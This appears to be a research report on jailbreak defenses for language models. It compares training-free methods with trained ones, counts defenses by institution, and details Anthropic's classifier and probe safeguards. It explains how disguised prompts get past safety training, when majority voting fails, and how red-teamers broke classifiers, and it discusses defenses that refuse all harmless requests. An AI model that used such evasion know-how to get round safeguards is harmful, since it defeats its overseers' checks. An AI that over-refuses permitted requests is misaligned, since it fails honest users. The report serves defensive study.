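# Training-free jailbreak defenses in Chinese university research: how common they are and why

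## Jailbreak defenses with and without training

A large language model writes by continuing the text it receives. Companies that offer one as an assistant also train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its safety rules forbid, and a jailbreak defense is anything a developer or outside researcher adds to make jailbreaks fail. Some defenses require training the model further or training a second model to check its work. Others, which researchers call training-free, leave the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) unchanged. They instead change the text around the request or intervene while the model writes.

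Groups at Chinese universities have published many training-free defenses, while American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on trained ones. Comparing the two requires defining some terms, partly because authors disagree about what counts as training.

### Why safety-trained models still fail

Suppose, as a harmless stand-in for a safety rule, that a model must never reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel. The model refuses when a user asks who did it, but gives the name when the user places the same question inside a longer text that presents it as some other task. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security). A transformation T turns a harmful prompt P, which the model would refuse, into a jailbreak prompt T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the model's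 response fulfils the intent of P. The judge sees P rather than T(P), because the disguise can hide what the user wanted.

The usual explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from Wei and colleagues and is summarised in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026). It identifies two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Objectives compete because training pushes a model to be both helpful and safe, and an input that appeals strongly enough to helpfulness can outweigh the safety training. Generalization is mismatched because a model learns language from far more text than it learns refusals from, so it can follow a question phrased in a way that no refusal example covered. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes the same failure as a lack of invariance, meaning that the output changes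 when the wording changes but the intent does not. This description suggests a remedy more than a rival cause. The remedy is to train the model until it refuses the disguised request as it does the plain one.

Models can give harmful help much more often when a request is disguised than when it is plain. In *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that two recent small models with no added defense gave harmful help on 3.67% and 2.51% of plainly harmful requests. Under nine kinds of jailbreak, an undefended system gave harmful help on 34% of attempts on average. The underlying requests differed between the two tests, so the disguise may not explain the whole gap.

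Leading commercial models can be jailbroken too, but some far more easily than others, so defenses evidently matter even if none is complete. The nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. The estimate was under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they put the likely cost above $14,000. The UK's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but it also measured a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart.

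### Where a defense can act

In a deployed system, the operator joins the disguised question about the novel to a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the model receives it. A prompt-level defense works on this combined text. It can add a reminder of the rule, rephrase the question to remove the disguise, or screen the question and block it.

The model next splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token in each of its layers. These vectors are the hidden states. A defender who can read them can look for signs of trouble that the wording conceals. The standard tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes

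p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and σ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of w and b come from labelled examples. A defender can also alter the hidden states, for example by adding a "steering direction", a vector that makes refusal more likely.

The model uses its hidden states to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that the opening words of a refusal remain among the more probable tokens even when a jailbreak is working. Suppose the model gives "The" (as in "The murderer is ...") a probability of 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.08. A defense that raises "Sorry" above "The" at this step will often turn the whole answer into a refusal, because each later token depends on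 the ones before it. Defenses that work on hidden states or token choice during generation are called decoding-time defenses.

Another model, or the same model prompted again, can read an answer and block or revise it. Disguising a harmful request helps the user less at this stage, because the harmful content may appear openly in the answer. The check delays the response if it waits for the full answer.

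Real systems combine several of these points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic, in which a linear probe screens every exchange using little compute. Only flagged exchanges go to a second check, which uses more compute and combines the probe with a separate safety classifier, a model trained to flag harmful requests or answers. That classifier evaluates the answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own.

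The remaining defenses change the model's weights, long before a request arrives. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good refusals, or use adversarial training, in which the model learns to resist attacks generated against it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still uses classifiers on text and hidden states, as well as monitoring after the fact.

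| Where the defense acts | What the defender needs | An example without training | An example with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Control over the text that reaches the model | A written reminder of the rules | A classifier that screens requests |
| Hidden states | The vectors inside the layers | Disputed, as explained below | A linear probe |
| Token choice | Candidate probabilities and control over the pick | A fixed rule that favors refusals | A fine-tuned second model that corrects the probabilities |
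| Finished answer | The text of the answer | A general chat model prompted to check it | A classifier that screens answers |
| Weights | The weights, training examples and computing power | None | Fine-tuning or adversarial training |

Xu and colleagues divide defenders by their access to the model. A black-box defender has only its inputs and outputs, while a white-box defender can also monitor or fine-tune its internals. Some cases fall between the two. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), for example, assumes a defender who can read the intermediate layers but cannot change the model's training. For an outside researcher, access depends mostly on the model. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, allows work at every point in the table. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service, so they can work only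 with the prompt and the finished answer. The model's developer can still work on its internals. Anthropic, for example, can put a probe inside Claude, which a university group cannot do.

Training-free defenses can still take a lot of compute to run. Fine-tuning uses a lot of compute once and adds little to each later answer, whereas many training-free methods call the model again for every request. In tests by Mia and colleagues, a defense that runs many slightly altered copies of each prompt raised one model's measured response time from 72 to 825 seconds.

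### Attack success and over-refusal

Most papers report the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain harmful help. Lower is better for the defender. A second measure is needed for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests:

attack success rate = successful jailbreak attempts ÷ all jailbreak attempts

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

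Suppose a test contains 200 jailbreak attempts and 250 harmless requests. Without a defense, 80 attempts succeed and the model refuses 5 harmless requests, so the attack success rate is 40% and the over-refusal rate is 2%. With a defense, 30 attempts succeed and the model refuses 20 harmless requests, so the rates are 15% and 8%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the operator minds turning away honest users. A program that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

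Mia and colleagues tested sixteen published defenses on a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts. Two of the defenses would rank first if judged only by attack success, which they reduced to 0% on both models, but they also rejected every harmless prompt.

Developers deliberately accept some over-refusal. Anthropic's post on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 describes a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity classifiers, which means the company blocks some requests it would prefer to allow in order to block more of the dangerous ones. Over-refusal rates also depend on which requests are counted. Researchers often test with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, which an overcautious defense will often refuse. A company may instead report refusals as a share of all its traffic, most of which is clearly harmless.

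Attack success rates from different papers are also hard to compare, because authors define success differently. Mia and colleagues count a response as a success if a language model judges that it gives meaningful assistance. Cunningham and colleagues require at least half the rubric score that an unprotected model achieves. Readers can therefore learn more from a drop in attack success within one paper than from the difference between two papers' figures.

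### What counts as training-free

*Friend or Foe* (2025) defines training-free defenses as measures "without parameter updates". A safety reminder typed into the system prompt clearly fits this definition, but it is unclear whether the definition covers defenses containing numbers that were fitted to examples but are not weights of the protected model.

A safety prompt can be trained while the model's weights stay fixed. The model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, and a researcher can adjust those vectors directly by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction used to train the model. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) treats a safety prompt as "continuous, trainable embeddings". *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) also tunes a prompt, and includes harmless instructions in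 the tuning so that the model does not start refusing them. The resulting vectors may not correspond to any words, and someone with access only to a chat service could not use them. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) adjusts the vectors anew for each request, using estimated gradients and a text-moderation system as the guide. The paper describes the method as one that "requires no retraining".

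Defenses that use hidden states raise the same difficulty. The simplest steering direction is the average hidden state on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. A few hundred examples can be enough to compute it, without gradient descent. The method in *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) needs no retraining of the protected model, but it does need a separate classifier trained on that model's hidden states. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call their defense training-free. They use 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions to estimate the center and spread of two regions in the space of hidden states, then measure which region a new answer is drifting toward. Statisticians have long used nearly the same calculation as a classifier, called quadratic discriminant analysis. SafeDecoding, by contrast, is clearly not training-free, although Xu and Jiang's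 group started from only 36 harmful queries when they fine-tuned a second model for it. The label depends on how a defense is fitted and indicates very little about how much data was used.

A third difficulty is the ready-made classifier. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a model that classifies content according to a written policy. A defender can install it without training anything because OpenAI has already trained it. According to the report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

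In the strict sense, a defense is training-free if nobody updated the weights of the protected model or a helper model for it, or fitted any of its other parameters to examples. Trying a few wordings or cut-offs by hand does not count as fitting, although the difference is small. In the loose sense, a defense is training-free if the defender does not update the weights of any language model. The defender may still tune a prompt by gradient descent, fit a probe or a steering direction, or install a classifier that someone else trained.

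A handwritten reminder and a general chat model prompted to check answers meet both definitions. TrajGuard and the tuned prompts meet only the loose one. SafeDecoding works at decoding time but meets neither, because it uses a helper model fine-tuned for the defense. Even a strictly training-free defense usually relies on training that someone else has done. For example, reminding a model of its rules works best if a developer has already trained it to refuse.

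### Chinese universities and Western developers

A paper counts as Chinese university research if a mainland Chinese university led the work, regardless of the authors' nationality. Hong Kong's universities are a separate group. The SoK survey qualifies because eleven of its twelve authors work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the other works at Microsoft. TrajGuard does not qualify because its authors work at a Chinese national research center. A Western developer is a company based in North America or Europe that trains large language models and offers them to others, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta.

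Comparing Chinese universities with Western developers changes both the country and the type of institution. If the universities favor training-free defenses and the developers favor trained ones, the cause could equally be something about China or something about universities. Two American teams show how resources can differ between institutions in the same country. Mia, Wu and colleagues, who work at Florida International University, ran their whole comparison of defenses on one server with two graphics processors, using models of four and eight billion parameters. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, fine-tuned classifiers from the company's own models, tried the system on the company's production traffic and drew on more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (organized attempts to break a safeguard in order to test it).

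Comparing Chinese universities with Western universities and with Chinese companies would help separate the effect of country from that of institution type. Neither comparison separates them completely, because company researchers also co-author university papers. The Shanghai survey, for example, has a Microsoft co-author.

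## How common training-free defenses are in Chinese university research

The claim that Chinese universities favor training-free defenses can mean either that most of the defenses they publish need no training or that they publish most of the world's training-free defenses. The second could be true without the first, because China publishes so much AI research of every kind.

No published study appears to settle either point. In *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Singh and Gupta (2026) analyzed 410 papers from two citation databases, but they examined growth, venues, citations and keywords, not countries or kinds of defense. They also searched mostly for names of attacks and excluded work that had appeared only as a preprint. The Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI came closer in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It found that Chinese researchers were releasing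 nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, and that 11 research groups, mostly at universities, had written a substantial portion of them. But it sorted the papers by research direction, such as alignment or robustness, not by whether a method needed training.

The best substitute is a tally from lists of defenses that other researchers have compiled. Such a tally is small and depends on what the compilers included, but it can still show whether the pattern is strong enough to need explaining.

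### Output and preference

Suppose researchers worldwide publish 100 papers on jailbreak defenses, 50 of them from Chinese universities, and 40% of the papers are training-free both at Chinese universities and elsewhere. Chinese universities would then produce 20 of the 40 training-free papers. That is half the total, even though their researchers are no more likely than others to write training-free papers.

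More generally, let c be the Chinese share of all defense papers, p the share of Chinese papers that are training-free, and q the same share for everyone else. Then

Chinese share of training-free papers = cp ÷ (cp + (1 − c)q)

If training-free methods make up the same share of defense papers from Chinese universities as from everyone else, Chinese universities' share of training-free papers will equal their share of all defense papers. For them to write 75% of training-free papers but only half of all defense papers, the training-free share of their defense papers would have to be three times everyone else's, for example 60% against 20%.

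A real preference for training-free defenses at Chinese universities can also be hard to see. If these universities wrote 27% of defense papers, and 60% of theirs were training-free against 40% elsewhere, they would account for only about 36% of training-free papers. A reader would see mostly non-Chinese training-free defenses and might conclude that there was no preference. The number of Chinese training-free papers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many defense papers Chinese universities produce overall and how often other researchers avoid training.

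### China's share of AI research

Nobody seems to have published China's share of jailbreak defense papers. The available figures cover broader fields and vary widely, mainly because they count different things.

The highest figure for China's share comes from AAAI (2026), the association that runs one of the largest AI conferences. About 20,000 of the nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track of its 2026 conference came from China, or about 69%. This is a share of submissions, not of accepted papers.

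In *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*, Ling reported an analysis of papers accepted at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contribution from the top 50 institutions, the United States for about 32% and Hong Kong for 7.7%. Mainland universities took the top four places, and Tsinghua University alone had 332 accepted papers. The 44% covers only the top 50 institutions, and China's share of papers from other institutions could be higher or lower.

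The closest figure by subject is for adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models and defenses against them, which includes jailbreak research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, reports on its *adversarial machine learning* page that Chinese organizations contributed to 27% of the field's English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, and American ones to 18%. An article counts toward every country where at least one of its authors works. Most of the 2019 to 2024 period came before chatbots were widely used.

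Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks China first in AI publications and citations overall. China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 for 2021. The news site iAfrica puts China's share of AI publications in 2024 at 17.8%, apparently of the world total, though its wording could also mean of East Asia's output.

Even if researchers in mainland China had no preference for training-free defenses, one would expect them to produce between a fifth and two fifths of the published ones, and perhaps two thirds of those submitted to a conference like AAAI. Someone who reads many new submissions could therefore easily get the impression that training-free defense is a Chinese specialty.

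### Three lists of defenses

The Shanghai survey by Xu and colleagues compares 20 defenses, grouped by where they act. Four screen the input, one changes the system prompt, seven fine-tune the model, four intervene during generation and four check the output. Xu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning defenses dominate because they build safety into the model itself, although each new model needs its own round of training.

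If the survey represents the field, this counts against the idea that training-free methods are the norm, but the conclusion depends on how one counts the defenses. Only seven of the 20 are in the fine-tuning group. Xu and colleagues separately list whether each defense requires fine-tuning of any model, and by that measure about 15 do. These include PAT, which tunes a piece of text placed before the user's request, and JBShield, which finds and adjusts directions in the hidden states. Neither changes the weights of a language model, and Mia and colleagues, in their survey from Florida International University, class both as leaving the model unmodified.

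Under the strict definition of training-free, which rules out fitting anything to examples, five of the 20 defenses qualify: Erase-and-Check, Self-Reminder, SmoothLLM, Self-Evaluation and AutoDefense. All five work without access to the model's internals, and three of them are the only defenses in the table that run the model several times for each request. Under the loose definition, which rules out only updating a language model's weights, ten of the 20 qualify.

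The Florida survey is larger. Mia and colleagues searched six databases and collections of papers, found 88 candidate defenses and kept 63. They group these by the part of an AI agent that each one protects: the model and its reasoning, its context and memory, its planning, its tools, or its communication with other agents. Of the 64 rows in their comparison tables, they mark 23 as modifying the model and 40 as not. They leave the cell for Self-Reminder blank, but Self-Reminder only adds text to the prompt, so 41 rows (64%) describe defenses that don't modify the model.

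That figure overstates the number of training-free defenses. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, ThinkGuard and Aligner leave the protected model unchanged, but each is itself a model trained for the purpose. Without them, 37 of the 64 remain, or 58%. Two others may also need to be excluded because they use auxiliary models during generation. The count may also omit some training-free defenses. For instance, Mia and colleagues mark GradSafe as modifying the model, although it only analyzes gradients to detect a jailbreak.

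Eight of the remaining 37 also differ from the rest because they restrict what an AI agent may do with its tools, memory or plans, or monitor it while it works. Progent, for example, checks every tool call against a written list of permissions. Such a system is training-free in the same sense as a password check. Leaving out these eight gives 29 of 56, or 52%.

The third list comes from *TeleAI-Safety*, a benchmark that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built at the AI institute of China Telecom, a state-owned telecommunications company. It includes 29 defenses, which they classify as 12 external to the model, 12 applied at inference time (while the model is in use) and five applied at training time. Five of the 24 external and inference-time defenses depend on a model trained for the defense, so 19 of the 29 (66%) are training-free under the loose definition. Eleven (38%) meet the strict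 one.

In all three lists, between half and two thirds of the defenses are training-free in the loose sense. These shares are for the whole research field, not Chinese research specifically.

### A tally of 41 defenses

The Shanghai and China Telecom lists are short enough to sort by institution. Together they contain 41 different defenses, eight of which appear in both. The Florida list is much longer and would be harder to sort reliably because the origins of many of its entries are less clear.

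The tally applies both definitions of training-free, with three further rules:

- The first author's institution counts as the lead.
- A defense counts as trained if its inventors trained a language model for it, even if later users can simply install the result.
- A defense that comes in trained and untrained versions counts as untrained.

None of the lists gives lead institutions. The lead institutions given below, and some of the judgments about whether a defense needs training, are based on background knowledge of the papers rather than a check of all 41 originals, so a few may be wrong.

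| Lead institution | Strictly training-free | Training-free only in the loose sense | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainland Chinese universities | EDDF, Goal Prioritization, ICD, RAIN | AVGAN, DRO, JBShield, PAT | Aligner, DELMAN, IBProtector, Safe RLHF, Safe Unlearning |
| Hong Kong universities | Self-Reminder | GradSafe, Gradient Cuff | None |
| Western universities | AutoDefense, Backtranslation, Erase-and-Check, LLM Self Defense, Paraphrase, RA-LLM, SmoothLLM | Perplexity Filter, RPO | Backdoor Alignment, C-AdvIPO, Deep Alignment, Layer-AdvPatcher, SafeDecoding, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs |
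| Western developers | None | None | Constitutional AI, Llama Guard, Prompt Guard |
| Others or unclear | Self-Evaluation | ABD, Hidden State Guard, RePE | Circuit Breakers, GuardReasoner, SCoT |

Mainland Chinese universities led 13 of the 41 defenses. Four of the 13 (31%) are strictly training-free, and eight (62%) are training-free in the loose sense. Training-free methods are therefore common in Chinese university research, but they are a majority only under the loose definition.

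Mainland Chinese universities led four of the 13 strictly training-free defenses in the tally (31%) and eight of the 24 loosely training-free ones (33%). They led 32% of all the defenses. We would expect such similar percentages if Chinese universities had no special preference for training-free methods.

The comparison with Western universities gives a similar result. Nine of their 15 defenses (60%) are training-free under the loose definition, and seven (47%) under the strict one. Under the strict definition, training-free defenses are more common at Western universities than at Chinese ones.

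These numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. Even if the 41 defenses were a random sample, the difference between 62% and 60% would have a margin of error of about 35 percentage points either way. The sample isn't random, because the compilers chose well-known methods and ones they could run. The two lists also differ noticeably. None of the five defenses in the Shanghai survey that clearly come from mainland universities is strictly training-free, compared with four out of ten in the China Telecom benchmark.

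The strict share for mainland universities also depends on how individual papers are classified. Goal Prioritization, from Tsinghua University, has both a prompt version and a fine-tuned version, and Mia and colleagues class it as modifying the model. EDDF compares each request with a stored library of known attacks, which could count as a kind of fitting. Moving Goal Prioritization to the trained column and EDDF to the loose one would cut the strict share from 31% to 15%.

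Counting Hong Kong as part of China would instead raise the loose share from 62% to 69%. It would also add Self-Reminder, probably the best-known prompt-level defense, whose first author worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. ABD and Hidden State Guard may have mainland origins, and including them too would raise the share to 72%. That would be consistent with a modest Chinese preference for training-free defenses, but it is still within the margin of error of the Western figure.

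### Papers from 2026

Most of the 41 defenses date from 2023 to 2025, and preferred methods in this field change quickly. The Florida survey allows a rough check on whether they have changed since. Of the 13 defenses that Mia and colleagues date to 2026, ten leave the model unmodified, compared with 31 of the 51 earlier ones. The increase comes from six controls on agents' tools, memory or behavior, of the kind described above. Of the other seven defenses from 2026, four leave the model unmodified, about the same share as among the earlier ones.

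Twelve papers released between January and November 2026 give some idea of the current variety of defenses. They can't be used to estimate what share of defenses are training-free, because they came from searches that sometimes included the words "training-free". Only one, *THRD* (2026), uses the term in its title. It describes a defense that adds up signs of risk over a whole conversation, using models prompted to act as evaluators.

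Several other defenses appear to leave the model unchanged. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) adds a safety report to the user's request before the protected model receives it. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) uses a single example in the prompt, as its title indicates. *DoubtProbe* (2026) describes a black-box method. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) and *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) use agents, but it is unclear from their titles whether those agents were trained for the task.

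Another group of defenses uses the model's hidden states, and the "training-free" label is most disputed for this group. *TERM* (2026) changes the hidden states during generation. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* and GUARD-SLM read them to detect an attack. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) also works during generation, but Mia and colleagues mark it as modifying the model.

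The remaining two appear to be trained defenses. *JPU* (2026) uses unlearning, which trains a model further to remove harmful knowledge or behavior. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026), by a team that includes several researchers from Sichuan University, trains a detector to recognize the same harmful intent in different languages. Chinese universities still publish trained defenses, as they did with Safe RLHF and Safe Unlearning.

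### Training-free defenses from American universities

American universities invented several of the training-free defenses that later papers use as standard comparisons, which suggests that training-free defense is not a response to something specific to China.

SmoothLLM, from the University of Pennsylvania, is an example of a training-free defense. Some jailbreaks depend on an exact string and stop working if a few characters change, so SmoothLLM makes several copies of the user's prompt and randomly alters a small share of the characters in each. It runs the model on every copy, checks whether most of the answers are refusals, and returns one of the answers from the majority.

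Suppose a jailbreak survives the random changes in 30% of copies, independently for each copy. With five copies, the attack wins the majority vote only if it succeeds in at least three, which happens about 16% of the time. With eleven copies, it wins about 8% of the time. But if the jailbreak relies on the meaning of the text and survives in 90% of copies, it wins a vote among five copies about 99% of the time. Voting helps the defender only when the jailbreak already fails in most copies, and each extra copy requires another run of the model.

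Erase-and-Check, from a Harvard-led team, also makes altered copies of the prompt, but it deletes tokens instead of changing characters. It runs a safety check on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the request if any of them fails. One of the shortened versions should contain the harmful request without the text that disguises it. The check can be an existing chat model with suitable instructions, though the researchers also tried a small trained classifier.

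AutoDefense, from Oregon State University and Pennsylvania State University, uses several copies of an ordinary model to check a finished answer. One analyzes the intention behind the answer, another infers what prompt might have produced it, and a third decides whether the user should see it. The copies need no further training, and they can check a closed model's answers.

American researchers give similar reasons for avoiding training. Mia and colleagues, who introduced GUARD-SLM, criticized training-based defenses for requiring costly human annotation and retraining. Those costs could affect a university lab in Florida as much as one in Wuhan.

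### Chinese and Western universities and developers

The clearest difference in the tally is between universities and companies. All three defenses from Western developers are trained, while universities in China and the West produce both trained and training-free defenses. Three is a very small number, partly because companies often release their safeguards in products rather than in papers that a survey would find. Companies also build nearly all notable AI models. According to Stanford HAI, industry alone produced 87 of the 95 released in 2025, and universities alone produced one.

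The tally includes no defenses from Chinese developers, unless Hidden State Guard comes from one. At least one Chinese developer, Alibaba, has trained its own safety classifier, Qwen3Guard. If other Chinese companies do the same, the contrast that prompted the original claim has more to do with the type of institution than with the country. In the table below, the loose count includes the strictly training-free defenses.

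| Group | Defenses in the tally | Strictly training-free | Loosely training-free | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainland Chinese universities | 13 | 4 (31%) | 8 (62%) | 5 (38%) |
| Western universities | 15 | 7 (47%) | 9 (60%) | 6 (40%) |
| Chinese developers | 0 | No data | No data | No data; Qwen3Guard is an example from outside the tally |
| Western developers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 (100%) |

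## Trained safeguards at Anthropic and other Western developers

All three defenses from Western developers in the tally required training, but the tally doesn't show why a company would choose to train. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" provide better evidence of the reasons, because the company's researchers also tried a training-free version and published a comparison.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who work mostly at Anthropic, introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers are separate models that screen users' messages and the replies from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. They cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic leaves its other rules to Claude's own training. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, each of which is a single approach that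 gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. Making one of these weapons takes many steps, so a person without expertise would need an approach that keeps working from one question to the next.

### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a written list of harmful and harmless categories. In the chemistry version, acquiring restricted chemicals is a harmful category and explaining high-school chemistry is a harmless one. Including the harmless categories improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that has learned the boundary between the two can be strict without refusing ordinary questions.

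Anthropic turns the list into training examples in several steps:

1. A version of Claude trained to help with anything, without safety training, writes questions for each category and then answers them.
2. Another model discards any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary questions and answers from contractors, so that the classifier also sees plenty of harmless material.

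Nobody has to label thousands of dangerous conversations by hand. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to read a prompt and predict a verdict as the next piece of text. The output classifier has a harder job, because Claude shows users its answer while still writing it. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. For an answer of T tokens, training minimizes

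L = λ · L_text + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1, ..., T

where y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows when the estimate is confidently wrong. L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. Keeping it in the sum discourages the classifier from losing what it learned as a language model.

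A classifier that checks an answer as it is being generated may stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues tested for this on about 10,000 jailbreak attempts by cutting each blocked answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the user would already have seen harmful content.

### Why Anthropic did not stop at prompts

The training-free alternative is to give a general model written instructions for judging each exchange. Anthropic had outside testers attack these prompted classifiers early in the project. Sharma and colleagues later compared three versions with the trained classifiers. One used instructions alone, another asked the model to reason before answering, and a third included 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of the three, refused fewer harmless requests and needed less computing power.

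The computing power was not quite equal, since the prompted versions ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the trained classifiers ran on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training thus had the advantage of letting a small model outperform a larger one. Adding more examples to the prompt improved the untrained version, but it still performed worse than the trained classifiers, and the examples made every request longer.

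Savings of this kind matter much more to a company than to a research group. Suppose that a trained classifier costs $500,000 more to build than a prompt costs to write, and that it saves a tenth of a cent per request. It would pay for itself after 500 million requests, which a popular chatbot may well receive. Researchers who test a defense on 10,000 prompts would save $10. A company and a research group would therefore have reason to choose different defenses even if they had the same computers and skills.

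Anthropic could also have trained Claude further, but in early experiments, training on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. Claude's existing safety training also achieved little against determined testers. On a sample of prompts from later tests, a model without that training gave harmful help on about 16% of the prompts, and the safety-trained model on about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

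### What the classifiers cost in January 2025

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that put security ahead of everything else. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

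An improved version was far more practical. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The refusal figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations and amounts to about 19 extra refusals, an increase that Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. This version of the classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to the prototype's broader rules, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Chemists would have noticed the classifiers more than other users would, because the classifiers blocked 26% of a set of very difficult but harmless chemistry questions. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes.

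Most of the extra computation went to processing prompts. In the sample used for the estimate, the average prompt had about 19,300 tokens, because users paste in long documents and the prompt includes earlier messages. The average answer had about 600 tokens, so prompts made up about 97% of the text the two classifiers processed.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. The test showed that skilled people could break the system within days, although it was harder on the classifiers than normal use would be, because an automatic grader told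 participants how well they were doing and Anthropic didn't fix weaknesses during the week.

### A cheaper system in January 2026

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer in the context of the request. In the earlier detective novel example, the answer "the second person you mentioned" gives away the murderer, but only to someone who has seen the question. An output classifier that reads only the answer would miss the giveaway.

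The exchange classifier was harder to jailbreak but used about 50% more computing power than the older design. The researchers then arranged two classifiers in a cascade. The first, which uses less computing power than the second, checks every exchange, and the second checks only those the first flags. Since flagging an exchange doesn't block it, the first classifier can raise many false alarms.

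If the cheap classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the expensive one 3, and 10% of exchanges go on to the expensive one, the average cost is

1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units per exchange

Running the second-stage classifier on everything would take 3 units of compute, so the cascade uses less than half as much. The first-stage classifier, which screens everything, accounts for 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 77%, of the cascade's compute, so making the second stage more efficient would save little. To reduce compute much further, Anthropic needed a more efficient way to screen everything.

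The answer was a linear probe, which uses the hidden states that Claude has to compute anyway. Those states already reflect the prompt, so the probe avoids the rereading that made up most of the cost in 2025. At each token t, it computes a score

z_t = w · h_t + b

where h_t joins the hidden states from all of Claude's layers into one long vector, and w and b are the values learned in training. During training, the probe averages the last 16 scores and turns the average into a probability:

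p_t = σ((z_t + z_(t−1) + ... + z_(t−15)) ÷ 16)

The averaging stops a single odd token from setting off an alarm. In live use, a running average has the same effect and uses less memory.

The researchers also had to account for training labels that each describe a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same sentences and only one later turns harmful, a simple training method would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm during the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in proportion to the exponential of its averaged score, so positions that look harmless count for little and a confident false alarm carries a heavy penalty.

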